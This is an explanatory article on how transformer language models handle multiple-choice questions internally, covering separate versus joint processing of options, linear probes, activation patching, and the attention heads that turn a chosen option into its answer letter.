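# Internal signals of answer correctness in transformer language models

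## What would it mean for a model to process answer options separately or jointly?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and often test them with multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade automatically. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that turn text into long lists of numbers and transform those numbers in a series of steps. Researchers can record the numbers while a model works through a question. Some of them carry information about which option is right, and some give a hint, before the model answers, of whether its answer will be right. This work is part of interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)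 surveys the field at length.

A model processes answer options separately if it evaluates whether each one is true independently of the others, and jointly if it compares them to select the best. Both methods may produce the same answer. But if a more convincing option is added, the model's assessment of the original options should change only if it processes them jointly. An internal signal of correctness would therefore mean different things in the two cases.

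*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple made-up question as an illustration: "Which animal is a mammal?" The options are (A) great white shark, (B) bottlenose dolphin, (C) rainbow trout and (D) common octopus.

### Inside a transformer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

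vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Since the layers only add to the residual stream, its value at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out this view of the transformer in detail in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation, which many papers call a hidden state. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers.

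The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains a number of attention heads, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what a head does at position i. It computes a weight for position i and for every earlier position, and these weights sum to one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by its weight and by a matrix W that the model learned in training, and it adds the total to the residual stream at position i:

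head output at i = Σ (over j ≤ i) a_ij · x_j · W

The condition j ≤ i makes the order of the options matter. Suppose the prompt lists the four animals, with the shark first and the octopus last, and ends with "Answer:". Heads at the octopus's tokens can draw on the shark, the dolphin and the trout, but heads at the shark's tokens can draw only on the question and the shark itself. The shark's activations are therefore identical whichever animals follow. As Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) point out in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, any running record of the best option so far must sit after that option. No activation can depend on all four animals before the fourth appears, and only the final position can draw on the entire prompt.

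At that final position, the model multiplies the last layer's activation by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

### Three ways to obtain an answer

These probabilities concern the next token, and an evaluator still has to turn them into a choice among animals. Early evaluations scored each option's text in its own prompt. The evaluator gives the model the question followed by "great white shark", notes how probable the model makes those words, and starts afresh with "bottlenose dolphin". Long options suffer under this rule, since every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so many evaluators average over tokens. If option m consists of n_m tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, its score is

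s_m = (1/n_m) · Σ (over t) log p(y_t | question, earlier tokens of option m)

A model can process each answer option in a separate prompt, which Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) call the cloze format in *Models Know Models Best*. For example, when the model processes the option "dolphin", the option "shark" is not in the prompt.

An evaluator can also display all four options first and then score the full text of each one as the continuation, or keep the same prompt and read only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the final position. Many benchmarks now use letters, as Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. With letters, the model has to select the dolphin and also connect it to "B". In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson and Wingate (2022) named this second step symbol binding, or letter binding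 when the symbols are letters.

The choice of format can greatly affect accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on eight benchmarks without giving them worked examples. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, average accuracy was 89.1% with letters and 62.6% with the cloze format. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze. Part of the explanation is that some questions make sense only when the model can see all the options, such as those that ask "which of the following" or offer "none of the above" as an answer. For HellaSwag, Lee and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary text prepares a model better for continuing a passage than for picking a letter. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that neither approach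 is always better.

The two formats differ both in whether the prompt includes the alternatives and in whether the evaluator scores a phrase or a letter, so the ARC-Easy gap does not prove that models compare options when they can. Scoring the option texts with all the options in the prompt helps separate these two differences, because it uses the same prompt as the letter format and scores the same text as the cloze format. Even then, listing the options might help simply by showing what sort of answer is expected.

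### Two definitions and a test

Liang and colleagues use "separate" and "joint" as names for prompts. The more interesting distinction concerns the computation. A model processes options separately if the score of an option depends on the question and that option only:

s_m = f(question, option m)

It processes them jointly if the score also depends on which other options are present:

s_m = f(question, option m, the other options)

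The cloze format guarantees separate processing because the other options are absent. A prompt that lists all the options allows joint processing but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a model could determine whether each animal is a mammal without using the other three options, and keep the four results independent until the end.

Answer options can interact at several stages. They may interact in the activations, when attention heads at the tokens for "dolphin" bring in information about "shark" and so change how the model represents "dolphin". They may stay separate until the decision, when heads at the final position collect information about each option and a strong candidate lowers another's score. Or they may interact only in the final normalisation, where a softmax turns four separately computed scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) describes classifiers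 of this last kind, which score each option by itself and then normalise. One of them reads all the options in a single pass, with an attention mask that prevents them from attending to one another.

Normalisation alone makes probabilities misleading as evidence. Leave the octopus out for a moment, and let the dolphin score 2, the shark 1 and the trout 0. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now remove the trout. The dolphin rises to 0.73 and the shark to 0.27, and it looks as though the trout had been holding both of them back. Yet neither score has changed. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, show this at once:

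log(p_dolphin / p_shark) = s_dolphin − s_shark = 2 − 1 = 1

The softmax total cancels in the ratio, so the log-odds of the dolphin over the shark are 1 with or without the trout. Choice theorists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it can fail under joint processing. If removing the trout also lowered the dolphin's score from 2 to 1.5 while the shark's stayed at 1, the log-odds would fall to 0.5 and the probabilities would be 0.62 for the dolphin and 0.38 for the shark. A change in log-odds when another option is added or removed is therefore a sign of joint processing.

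Removing the shark would turn the dolphin from option B into option A. Models are often biased toward particular letters or positions, so the log-odds could move because of the dolphin's new label and position rather than the shark's absence. Removing the last option, or replacing one animal with another in the same slot, avoids this problem. Almost any edit to a prompt also shifts the logits a little, so small changes are hard to interpret without knowing how far the log-odds move when an option is only reworded.

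Constant log-odds do not prove separate processing either. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output, as Ferrando and colleagues mention in a footnote, so an extra option that raised every other score equally would leave the log-odds between those options unchanged. Joint processing, as defined here, also need not involve a deliberate comparison. Attention weights sum to one, so an added option that draws some weight takes it from the others. That could be enough to alter their scores even in a model that does nothing we would call comparison.

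### Looking inside: probes and patching

The log-odds test uses outputs only. To find out what the activations hold, researchers train probes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from an activation. The common choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a single number. The researcher records activations from many questions, for example at the option boundary, the token (often a newline) that ends each option. Each activation gets a label, such as 1 for the right option and 0 for a wrong one. Training picks the w and b that make these labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large values in w. The penalty is there because a vector of several thousand numbers can fit a small data set by chance. Training doesn't change the language model.

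Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. A difference-of-means probe finds its direction more simply, by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other. Using linear probes is consistent with the hypothesis that models represent many properties as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains this hypothesis for non-specialists.

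Accuracy is a poor measure for this kind of probe because, with one right option in four, a probe that labels every option "wrong" is correct 75% of the time. Wong and colleagues therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct option scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A probe that gives every option the same score gets 0.5, which is chance level, and a perfect ranking gets 1. Suppose the correct answer is the dolphin, and a probe gives the shark 0.7, the dolphin 0.6, the trout 0.2 and the octopus 0.1. The dolphin scores above two of the three wrong options, so the AUROC within this question is 0.67, even though the probe ranks the shark first.

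Researchers normally pool options from many questions before computing AUROC, so the dolphin is also compared with wrong answers about planets and chemistry. A respectable pooled AUROC can hide mistakes within individual questions, so Wong and colleagues also count how often the option with the highest probe score is correct. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't show whether a probe score of 0.8 corresponds to being right 80% of the time.

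A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this gap as a main limitation of the method. His review covers experiments in which researchers projected a property out of the activations and then checked whether the model got worse at its own task, and probes did not always pick out features that the model used. A successful probe also does not show whether the model processed the answer options separately or jointly, because it may read "mammal" off the dolphin's activation whether or not the shark influenced that activation.

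Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing that activation. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes the method as two prompts and three runs. For example, the first prompt could be the mammal question with dolphin as option B, and the second could swap dolphin and trout so that the answer is C. The model should answer both correctly. The researcher runs the second prompt and stores the activation at the final position after layer 20, then runs the first prompt normally for reference. In the third run, the researcher repeats the first prompt but replaces the activation at the same layer and position with the stored one, and lets the remaining layers continue. If the output changes from B to C, the copied activation carried enough information to determine the letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues repeat the procedure at every layer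 to find where the patch begins to change the answer.

Results are often partial, so Wong and colleagues put them on a scale:

faithfulness = (patched logit − original logit) / (source logit − original logit)

All three logits are for the source run's answer, which is C here. If C's logit is 10 in the source run and 4 in the original run, and patching raises it from 4 to 7, the faithfulness is 0.5.

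Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. In their worked example, the first test finds one component and the second finds three. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is stricter, arguing that a patching effect identifies one sufficient way to change the output, that other pathways may serve equally well, and that strict necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input. It still recommends testing in both directions as a practical step. Ferrando and colleagues add that later parts of a model sometimes compensate for an intervention, which can make an important component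 look unimportant.

Patching can also strengthen the log-odds test. If a researcher replaces the activations at the tokens for shark (option A) with those from another animal, and the log-odds between dolphin (B) and trout (C) shift, then the content of option A causally affects the relative probabilities of B and C.

### Right option, chosen option, right answer

Every one of these methods needs a target, and three different targets go by the name of "correctness" in loose usage. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, keeps them apart in notation. Each option has a score s_m. The model selects the option with the highest score, the answer key names the right option, and the model's answer is correct if the two coincide. Suppose the model picks the shark:

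| Target | Shark | Dolphin | Trout | Octopus | Question as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option correctness: is this option right? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Selection: does the model choose this option? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Answer correctness: is the model's answer right? | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Option correctness depends on facts about animals, so it would be the same for any model, while selection depends on this model's behaviour. Answer correctness applies to the question as a whole. Its share of positive cases equals the model's accuracy, whereas option correctness and selection are always positive for one option in four.

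Even careful work can conflate option correctness with selection. Wong and colleagues define their label as 1 for the right option, but then describe the same probe as predicting the option that the model will select, and they treat the "true correct option" and the model's output as the same thing when reporting results. When a model is strong, the two sets of labels are nearly identical. If it answers 90% of four-option questions correctly, the labels differ only on the remaining 10%, and only for two of the four options in each, which is 5% of all labels. A probe trained on either target will therefore look excellent on the other. We can tell which one the probe has learned only from questions the model gets wrong, and if the model never erred, a probe of answer correctness would have no negative cases.

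## Does the model judge each option as it reads it?

A transformer reads "great white shark" before "bottlenose dolphin", so it could work out that a shark is not a mammal before it reads any other option. It could also judge all the options at the final position, after reading the whole list. Wong and colleagues looked for early judgements in two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used the 2,365 four-option questions in the ARC-Easy test set and a much easier set of 100 colour questions. A typical colour question is "This object is white. What color is this object?", with the options white, grey, black and brown. Earlier versions of the task named a real object such as a banana, whose colour a model may have learned in training. With "this object" instead, the model only has to find the colour in the prompt and output the matching letter.

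### Traces of the previous option

The study starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If M is a matrix with one activation per row, the singular value decomposition

M = U Σ Vᵀ

gives these directions as the columns of V, with the largest variation first. Plotting the first two gives a flat picture of a space with thousands of dimensions. PCA receives no labels, so if right and wrong options still separate in the picture, the difference between them must account for a good part of the variation.

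In the colour task, activations at the letter tokens formed a cluster for each letter, with A's cluster far from the rest. The clusters were also divided internally. Activations at C, for example, differed depending on whether B was the right option, most clearly in the middle layers. This pattern would appear if the model kept track of whether it had already read the right answer. Activations at A cannot hold that information because no option comes before it. That may be why A's cluster is separate, but the reason may also simply be that A starts the list. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the options in place, Llama's clusters still mostly followed the order of the list. Qwen's clusters changed substantially, so its activations seem to reflect both position and alphabetical order.

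In the colour task, however, the right colour is the only option that appears in the question, so the split might only reflect whether a word has occurred before. The same plots for 200 ARC-Easy questions show only hints of a separation, for example at layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. That isn't surprising, since science options differ in many ways besides being right or wrong, and any of these differences could account for the two directions of greatest variation. A probe can find a direction that accounts for much less of the variation.

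### A probe at the option boundary

Wong and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the activation at the newline that ends each option. They trained it on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions and tested it on the rest, keeping all four options of a question in the same set. The probe did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed strong up to the last layer. AUROC and the share of questions in which the right option got the highest score both followed this pattern.

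Without retraining, the same probe reached 1.0 on the colour questions for both AUROC and the share of correct top choices, from layer 12 to layer 27 in Llama and from layer 20 to layer 35 in Qwen. Every right colour scored above every wrong one, so the probe had learned more than the vocabulary of school science. It is less certain that the direction means "correct", because the question names the right colour, and a direction that measured how well an option fits the words of the question would also pass this test.

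The perfect score also implies that the model does not need to compare options when the task is to copy a colour. The activation at the end of option A cannot depend on B, C or D, because the model has not read them yet. The right colour was almost certainly option A in some of the 100 questions, and in those its activation already scored higher than that of any wrong colour in the set.

Wong and colleagues describe their probe's labels inconsistently, so it is not entirely clear whether the labels mark the correct option or the one the model selected. The formal definition and the description of a later probe both refer to the correct option, so the labels most probably come from the answer key and the probe measures option correctness. Separate results for the questions the model gets wrong could settle this, but the paper does not report them.

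### From position to letter

A score for each option is not yet a choice. To find out when the activations contain the winner, Wong and colleagues trained a probe with four outputs, one for each of A to D:

p = softmax(W · h + b)

Here W has four rows, one per answer. They trained such probes on activations at the newline that ends the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (", which prompts the model for a letter. At the newline, the probe could identify the right answer from the intermediate layers on. At the answer tokens, it did poorly until the late layers, where its accuracy rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. Accuracy at the newline did not keep rising with depth. They suggest that the newline no longer needs to hold the information in a clean form once attention heads have copied it to the answer tokens.

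In an ordinary prompt the second option is always B, so a probe that outputs "B" may be detecting either the option's place in the list or its letter. To tell which, the researchers shuffled the letters but not the options. If the four animals are now labeled C, A, D and B, in that order, the dolphin is still second but the right letter is A. Without retraining, the probe at the end of the list still pointed to the second place and failed completely to identify the new letter. Near the answer, the new letter could be read almost perfectly from late layers, but the place no longer could, so the right option's place becomes readable before its letter does.

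The model can record that the second animal is a mammal without comparing it with the shark, so this record doesn't show that the model has compared the options by the end of the list. The comparison could also happen later in the network, where Eliasof finds it using token covariance maps, which measure how token positions vary together.

### Moving the signal between options

Probes show only what someone could read from the activations, so Wong and colleagues also patched them. Instead of copying a whole activation, they changed it only along the probe's direction. Let w be that direction, scaled to length one, h the activation at an option's newline in the run they want to change, and h′ the stored activation from the source run. Then

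h_patched = h + (w · h′ − w · h) · w

The patch changes the activation only along w, so that its coordinate there matches the stored activation's. This is the smallest change that makes the two coordinates match.

Suppose the dolphin is option B in the source run. The researchers built the other prompt either by swapping the contents, so that the dolphin became C and the trout B, or by leaving the animals in place and swapping the two letters. The right answer becomes C either way. They could then paste each stored value onto the same animal or onto the same letter. The table gives the faithfulness of each patch, where 0 means the logit of B did not move and 1 means it reached its level in the source run.

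| Model and change | Same content, probe direction | Same content, whole activation | Same letter, probe direction | Same letter, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters swapped | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama, contents swapped | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, letters swapped | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, contents swapped | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The probe direction had a large effect only when the researchers matched options by letter. They take this as a sign that the direction is tied to the letter and may later help link the winning option to it. A simpler explanation is that w measures correctness. The dolphin is right in both prompts, so its coordinate along w should be about the same in both, and matching by animal changes almost nothing. Matching by letter gives the dolphin's high coordinate to the trout and the trout's low one to the dolphin,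 so the model should treat the trout as right and move toward B. Llama moved 75% to 87% of the full distance, and Qwen moved 38% to 45%. On this reading, the table is good evidence that the models use the signal at the option boundary, and that in Qwen it is only part of what decides the answer.

Pasting the dolphin's entire activation back onto the dolphin moved the answer to B by at least 0.70 in all four cases, so besides correctness, the newline must also hold something that connects the dolphin with its old letter or place. The low value of 0.18 for Llama is harder to explain, but Wong and colleagues suspect that the pasted activation clashes with the text around it.

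They also patched the four-way probe, replacing the part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by the four rows of W:

h_patched = h + P · (h′ − h)

where P projects onto that space. At the end of the list this had almost no effect, although the probe could read the winner there. The effect rose sharply only at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer, where faithfulness even went above 1. The authors conclude that the earlier signal is a local record, which the model turns into a form that controls the output only after it meets the answer prompt.

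The patch at the end of the list may also have failed because it changes only one newline and leaves the newlines after the shark, the dolphin and the trout as they were. Attention heads at the bracket can still read those directly. If the model gets its answer this way, the summary at the end of the list is a by-product, and editing it should have no effect. This would fit the success of the single-direction patch, which changed the individual options. The four-way patch can alter up to four directions instead of one, so it probably did not fail because it changed too few directions, though Wong and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of patch too closely.

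### A similar signal in a larger model

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a second network to break activations down into features, which are directions learned so that only a few are active at a time. In their example, the model must choose whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. "Correct answer" features were active on the tokens of 1945. An attention head attends more to an earlier token when the vectors at the two positions match better. These features improved the match, so heads at the end of the prompt attended to that option. When the researchers weakened the features on 1945 and added them to one of the wrong years, the model's answer changed.

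In preliminary results published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the "correct answer" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku usually stayed stronger on the right option even when the model picked the wrong one.

### The case against a "correct answer feature"

The LessWrong post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that the main way models answer multiple-choice questions cannot be a "correct answer feature", a direction that marks how good an option is on that option's last token or tokens. Such a feature works only if the model can tell whether the option is right from the text up to that point, and sometimes it can't. For example, if the question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors and the first option is rock, the feature has no correct value there, because rock beats scissors but loses to paper and the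 model hasn't read the second option yet. The same problem arises when an important detail, or the question itself, comes after the options.

This is logically right, but the rock-paper-scissors case only rules out a complete set of verdicts in which each option's verdict is stored on that option's own tokens. The model could still store verdicts on later tokens. By the end of the second option it has read both hands, so it could record there whether the second one wins, which is enough to determine the answer when there are two options. The PCA plots suggest that models do store information about one option at the tokens of the next. The problem doesn't arise for the mammal question.

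Prompts that put the question last are a greater difficulty, since no token of any option can then depend on the question. The author tested Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on four kinds of question: ARC-Easy, one-digit addition, matching words to definitions, and finding a given word among the options. Accuracy was usually lower with the question last, and the post calls the difference small. For some models it was very large:

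| Model on ARC-Easy | Question first | Options first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 91.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 98.0% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct | 98.6% | 91.8% |

On another kind of question, the 70B-Instruct model dropped from 80.8% to 44.4% with the options first. In one case, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct instead rose from 41.8% to 74.8%.

For the internal comparison, the author chose three pairs of model and task with at least 90% accuracy in both orders: 70B-Instruct on ARC-Easy, 3B-Instruct on definitions, and 3B on finding a word. For each pair, the author ranked the attention heads by direct effect, which is how much a head's own output raises the logit of the right letter without help from later layers, and kept the heads that together supplied at least 80% of it. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical, and the strongest heads were the same and ranked the same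 way. Since the feature can't work when the question comes last, the author infers that models mainly rely on something else in both orders.

The post lists several limits. Its argument does not rule out a correctness feature that operates in particular cases or helps another mechanism. All the models studied belong to the Llama 3 family. A list of heads also does not fully describe a mechanism, because the feature might act indirectly or through the same heads that the other method uses.

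That last possibility deserves more weight than the post gives it. Heads with a large direct effect are those that output the letter, and the model needs them however it has identified the right option. In the mechanism that Kamath and colleagues describe, a head attends to the tokens that best match its query. With the question first, the match could depend on a correctness signal. With the question last, the same head could match the content of the question against the content of each option. The list of heads would then be identical even though different signals guided them. The choice of cases also favours the post's conclusion. A model that depends heavily on judging each option as it reads it should do badly when the question comes last, and the 90% threshold excludes such models. Llama 3.1-8B, which loses 36 points on ARC-Easy, would have been a more informative case.

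### What the option tokens have already read

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested a related change of order in 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using questions that come with a passage to read. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and then the options. It was 54.5% when the passage came at the end, almost the same as with no passage. The final position can attend to the passage in either order, but the option tokens can attend to it only when it comes first.

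Two experiments tested whether this matters. In the better order, Ok and Lee blocked only the attention from the option tokens to the passage, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. In the worse order, they replaced the middle- and later-layer activations at the option tokens with those from the better order, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

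The blocking result probably overstates how much the models depend on the options having access to the passage. The options also lack that access in the worse order, where the models still reached 54.5%, so some of the drop to 42.5% must come from the disruption that blocking causes. Patching is a cleaner test, and it recovered about 40% of the gap between the two orders, so the information in the option tokens makes a real difference to the answer. We can't tell from this experiment whether the useful part is a judgment of each option or just a richer representation of its meaning in light of the passage.

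Both findings can therefore hold. When the question comes first, the models seem to evaluate the options as they read them and use the result later. When it comes last, they have to match question and options afterwards. Small models do this perfectly well if the task is to find a given word. The largest models do it nearly as well for school science, but an 8-billion-parameter model does much worse. The post does refute the stronger claim that a verdict on each option's own tokens is the only way to reach an answer. How much a model relies on such verdicts when the question comes first is still unknown. Removing the probe direction from every option boundary in a model like 70B-Instruct would help to find out, since accuracy should hardly suffer if the model can match question and options afterwards instead.

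### One option at a time

In a full list, every option after the first comes after other options, so a signal at its boundary could already reflect a comparison. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) avoided this by giving each model the topic, the question and a single option per prompt. The probes used the activation at the option's last token, in six models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The 1,869 school mathematics questions came from Eedi, a collection that links many wrong options to the misconception behind them. For example, one question asks students to solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7, and the wrong option 2 ≤ n has the label "uses the same operation rather than the inverse".

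The trained probes had difficulty telling right options from wrong ones. They were 74.3% to 78.9% accurate, close to the 75% accuracy of rejecting every option. Kavuri and colleagues rely more on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong options. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of options the probe puts in a class that belong there) and recall (the share of options in that class that the probe finds). Rejecting every option gives a macro-F1 of 0.43, and guessing in the right proportions gives 0.50. The probes scored from 0.575 in the weakest model to 0.706 in the strongest. On a second set of word problems with five options each, they scored from 0.477 to 0.638, and for one model they never beat chance.

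Misconceptions were easier to decode than correctness. For each wrong option, a probe picked the right misconception out of 23 in 41% to 47% of cases, compared with 9.6% for always naming the most common one. It did almost as well, at 40% to 45%, from the question alone, before any option had appeared. In all six models, misconceptions could also be decoded at earlier layers. Misconception probes reached 80% of their best score above chance at 28% to 53% of the way through the layers, while correctness probes did so at 57% to 96%.

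The type of question can indicate the likely mistake, so this doesn't necessarily show that models foresee typical mistakes before they can recognise the right answer. Most mistakes on rounding questions are rounding mistakes, and a probe that detects the topic will often identify the right misconception. Kavuri and colleagues reduce this problem by testing on topics absent from training, but they accept that part of the signal may come from such properties of the question. Topic can't help predict option correctness in the same way, because every question has exactly one right option, and a probe predicting the right letter from the question alone stayed close to chance.

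The weak correctness signal doesn't show that models need the other options in order to judge one, because too much else differs from the ARC-Easy experiment. To recognise the solution of an inequality, a model has to calculate, and small models may not manage this in a single pass through their layers. Kavuri and colleagues also used a much weaker penalty on large probe weights than Wong and colleagues did, which makes it easier for a probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. A fairer test would use the same questions with one option and with four. The existing ARC-Easy activations could also help, since option A always comes before the others. If the probe separates right from wrong answers as well in slot A as in slot D, seeing the other options first contributes little to the judgement.

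## How does the chosen option become the letter the model outputs?

A model that has chosen the bottlenose dolphin still has to output its letter, "B". Wong and colleagues found that activations at the end of the list already encode the correct option's position, but its letter is encoded only near the answer. Only attention can move information from the list to the final position, so much of the research on this step is about which attention heads do this and what they copy.

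### Heads that attend to the right letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. They chose six topics on which Chinchilla did well from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 exam-style questions. For every attention head and feed-forward part, they calculated the direct effect on the right letter's logit, relative to the average logit of the four letters. Of more than 5,000 components, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward parts supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, Chinchilla usually gave the first question's letter.

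Some of the 32 heads attended to all four letters about equally, and others always attended to the same one. Another group, which the paper calls "correct letter heads", attended from the final position to the token of the right letter and raised that letter's logit.

At first sight this is puzzling. The token "B" comes before "bottlenose dolphin", so its activation can't contain a verdict on the dolphin. The head must get that information from somewhere else. An attention head computes a query vector q at the position it writes to and a key vector k_j at each position j it can read from. The attention weights depend on how well they match:

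a_j ∝ exp(q · k_j)

The letter tokens supply the keys, but the query comes from the final position, which can draw on the whole prompt. In preliminary work, Lieberum and colleagues found other heads, "content gatherers", that attend from the final position to the end of the correct option's text. The most prominent is in layer 24, and its output affects the queries of correct letter heads in later layers. In the mammal question, a content gatherer would bring information about the dolphin to the final position. A later head would use that information to form a query that matches the key at "B", and copy "B" to the output.

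The paper also describes another possible method, which needs no content gatherer. Each letter's token can hold information about the options before it. A head could ignore any letter that comes after the right answer and, among the remaining letters, attend most to the one with the most wrong options before it. C and D come after the dolphin, so the head would ignore them. It would attend more to B than to A, because one wrong option precedes B and none precedes A. One head in layer 30 may do something like this.

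To see what the correct letter heads match on, the researchers reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which did not weaken the heads' effect. The keys at A, B, C and D then formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries tended to point toward the correct letter's cluster. The corners could represent positions in the list or the letters themselves. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the reduced queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss that patching should recover. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did poorly on that task. The heads therefore seem to use both a general signal for "Nth item in a list" and something specific to A, B, C and D.

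### Reading the answer layer by layer

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the same step in three much smaller open models. Besides patching the final position, they used vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation at the final position after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer, and W_U is the matrix that turns the result into logits. These logits show what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

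Patching and the logit lens point to different layers. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching began to change the answer decisively at layer 24, and a single attention head caused this effect. Under the logit lens, the correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. So the final position contains enough information to determine the answer a few layers before the output matrix can decode that information as a letter. The main layers were largely the same for a colour-copying task and for HellaSwag, although Olmo performed much worse on HellaSwag.

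Only one to four of the 32 attention heads in a layer noticeably affected any letter's score. The feed-forward parts raised the scores of all four letters together, while attention raised the correct letter's score above the rest. This makes sense because only attention can use information from earlier in the prompt, where the answer options are listed.

When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, although none of these was a label in the prompt. They switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched between prompts that had the right option in the same place, but with letters as labels in one and numbers in the other. In Olmo, layer 29 now mattered most instead of layer 24. They suggest in a footnote that layer 24 carries the option's place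 and layer 29 the symbol found there. That would also explain the early probability on A to D, since B is the usual label for a second option and the model would represent the option's place before its actual label.

### A pointer into the list

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, turned this idea into a hypothesis that they could test. It has two steps:

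prompt → place of the right option (1 to 4) → symbol at that place

The first result works as a pointer, a number the model uses to find the right label. To distinguish this pointer from the label symbol itself, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differ in the order of the options, their labels, or both. Suppose the correct answer, dolphin, is the second option in the first prompt, which has labels A to D. In the second prompt it is the third option and the labels are Q, Z, R and X, so the correct output is R. The researchers copy part of an activation from the second prompt into a run on the first. If that part encodes the answer's position, the model should look up the third label in the first prompt and output C. If it encodes the symbol, the model should output R. If it encodes neither, the output should stay B.

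An activation may hold both kinds of information, so the researchers used distributed alignment search to learn a subspace whose contents behave like only one of them. The table gives the share of cases in which the output matched the prediction at the best layer.

| Model and questions | Place, trained subspace | Place, whole activation | Symbol, trained subspace | Symbol, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
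| Gemma-2 2B, colours | 96% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, colours | 93% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours | 96% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 2B, ARC-Easy | 88% | 74% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 84% | 72% | 99% | 100% |

The subspace for the option's place had only 16 dimensions. The whole activation also scores fairly well, partly because some prompt pairs change the order but not the labels, so both hypotheses predict the same output for those pairs. The timing also supports the pointer account. In Gemma, information about the place moved from the token of the right letter to the final position in the middle layers, and the symbol appeared there only later. Since the letter's token comes before the option's text, this information presumably records only the option's place, such as "third item", and not whether the option is right.

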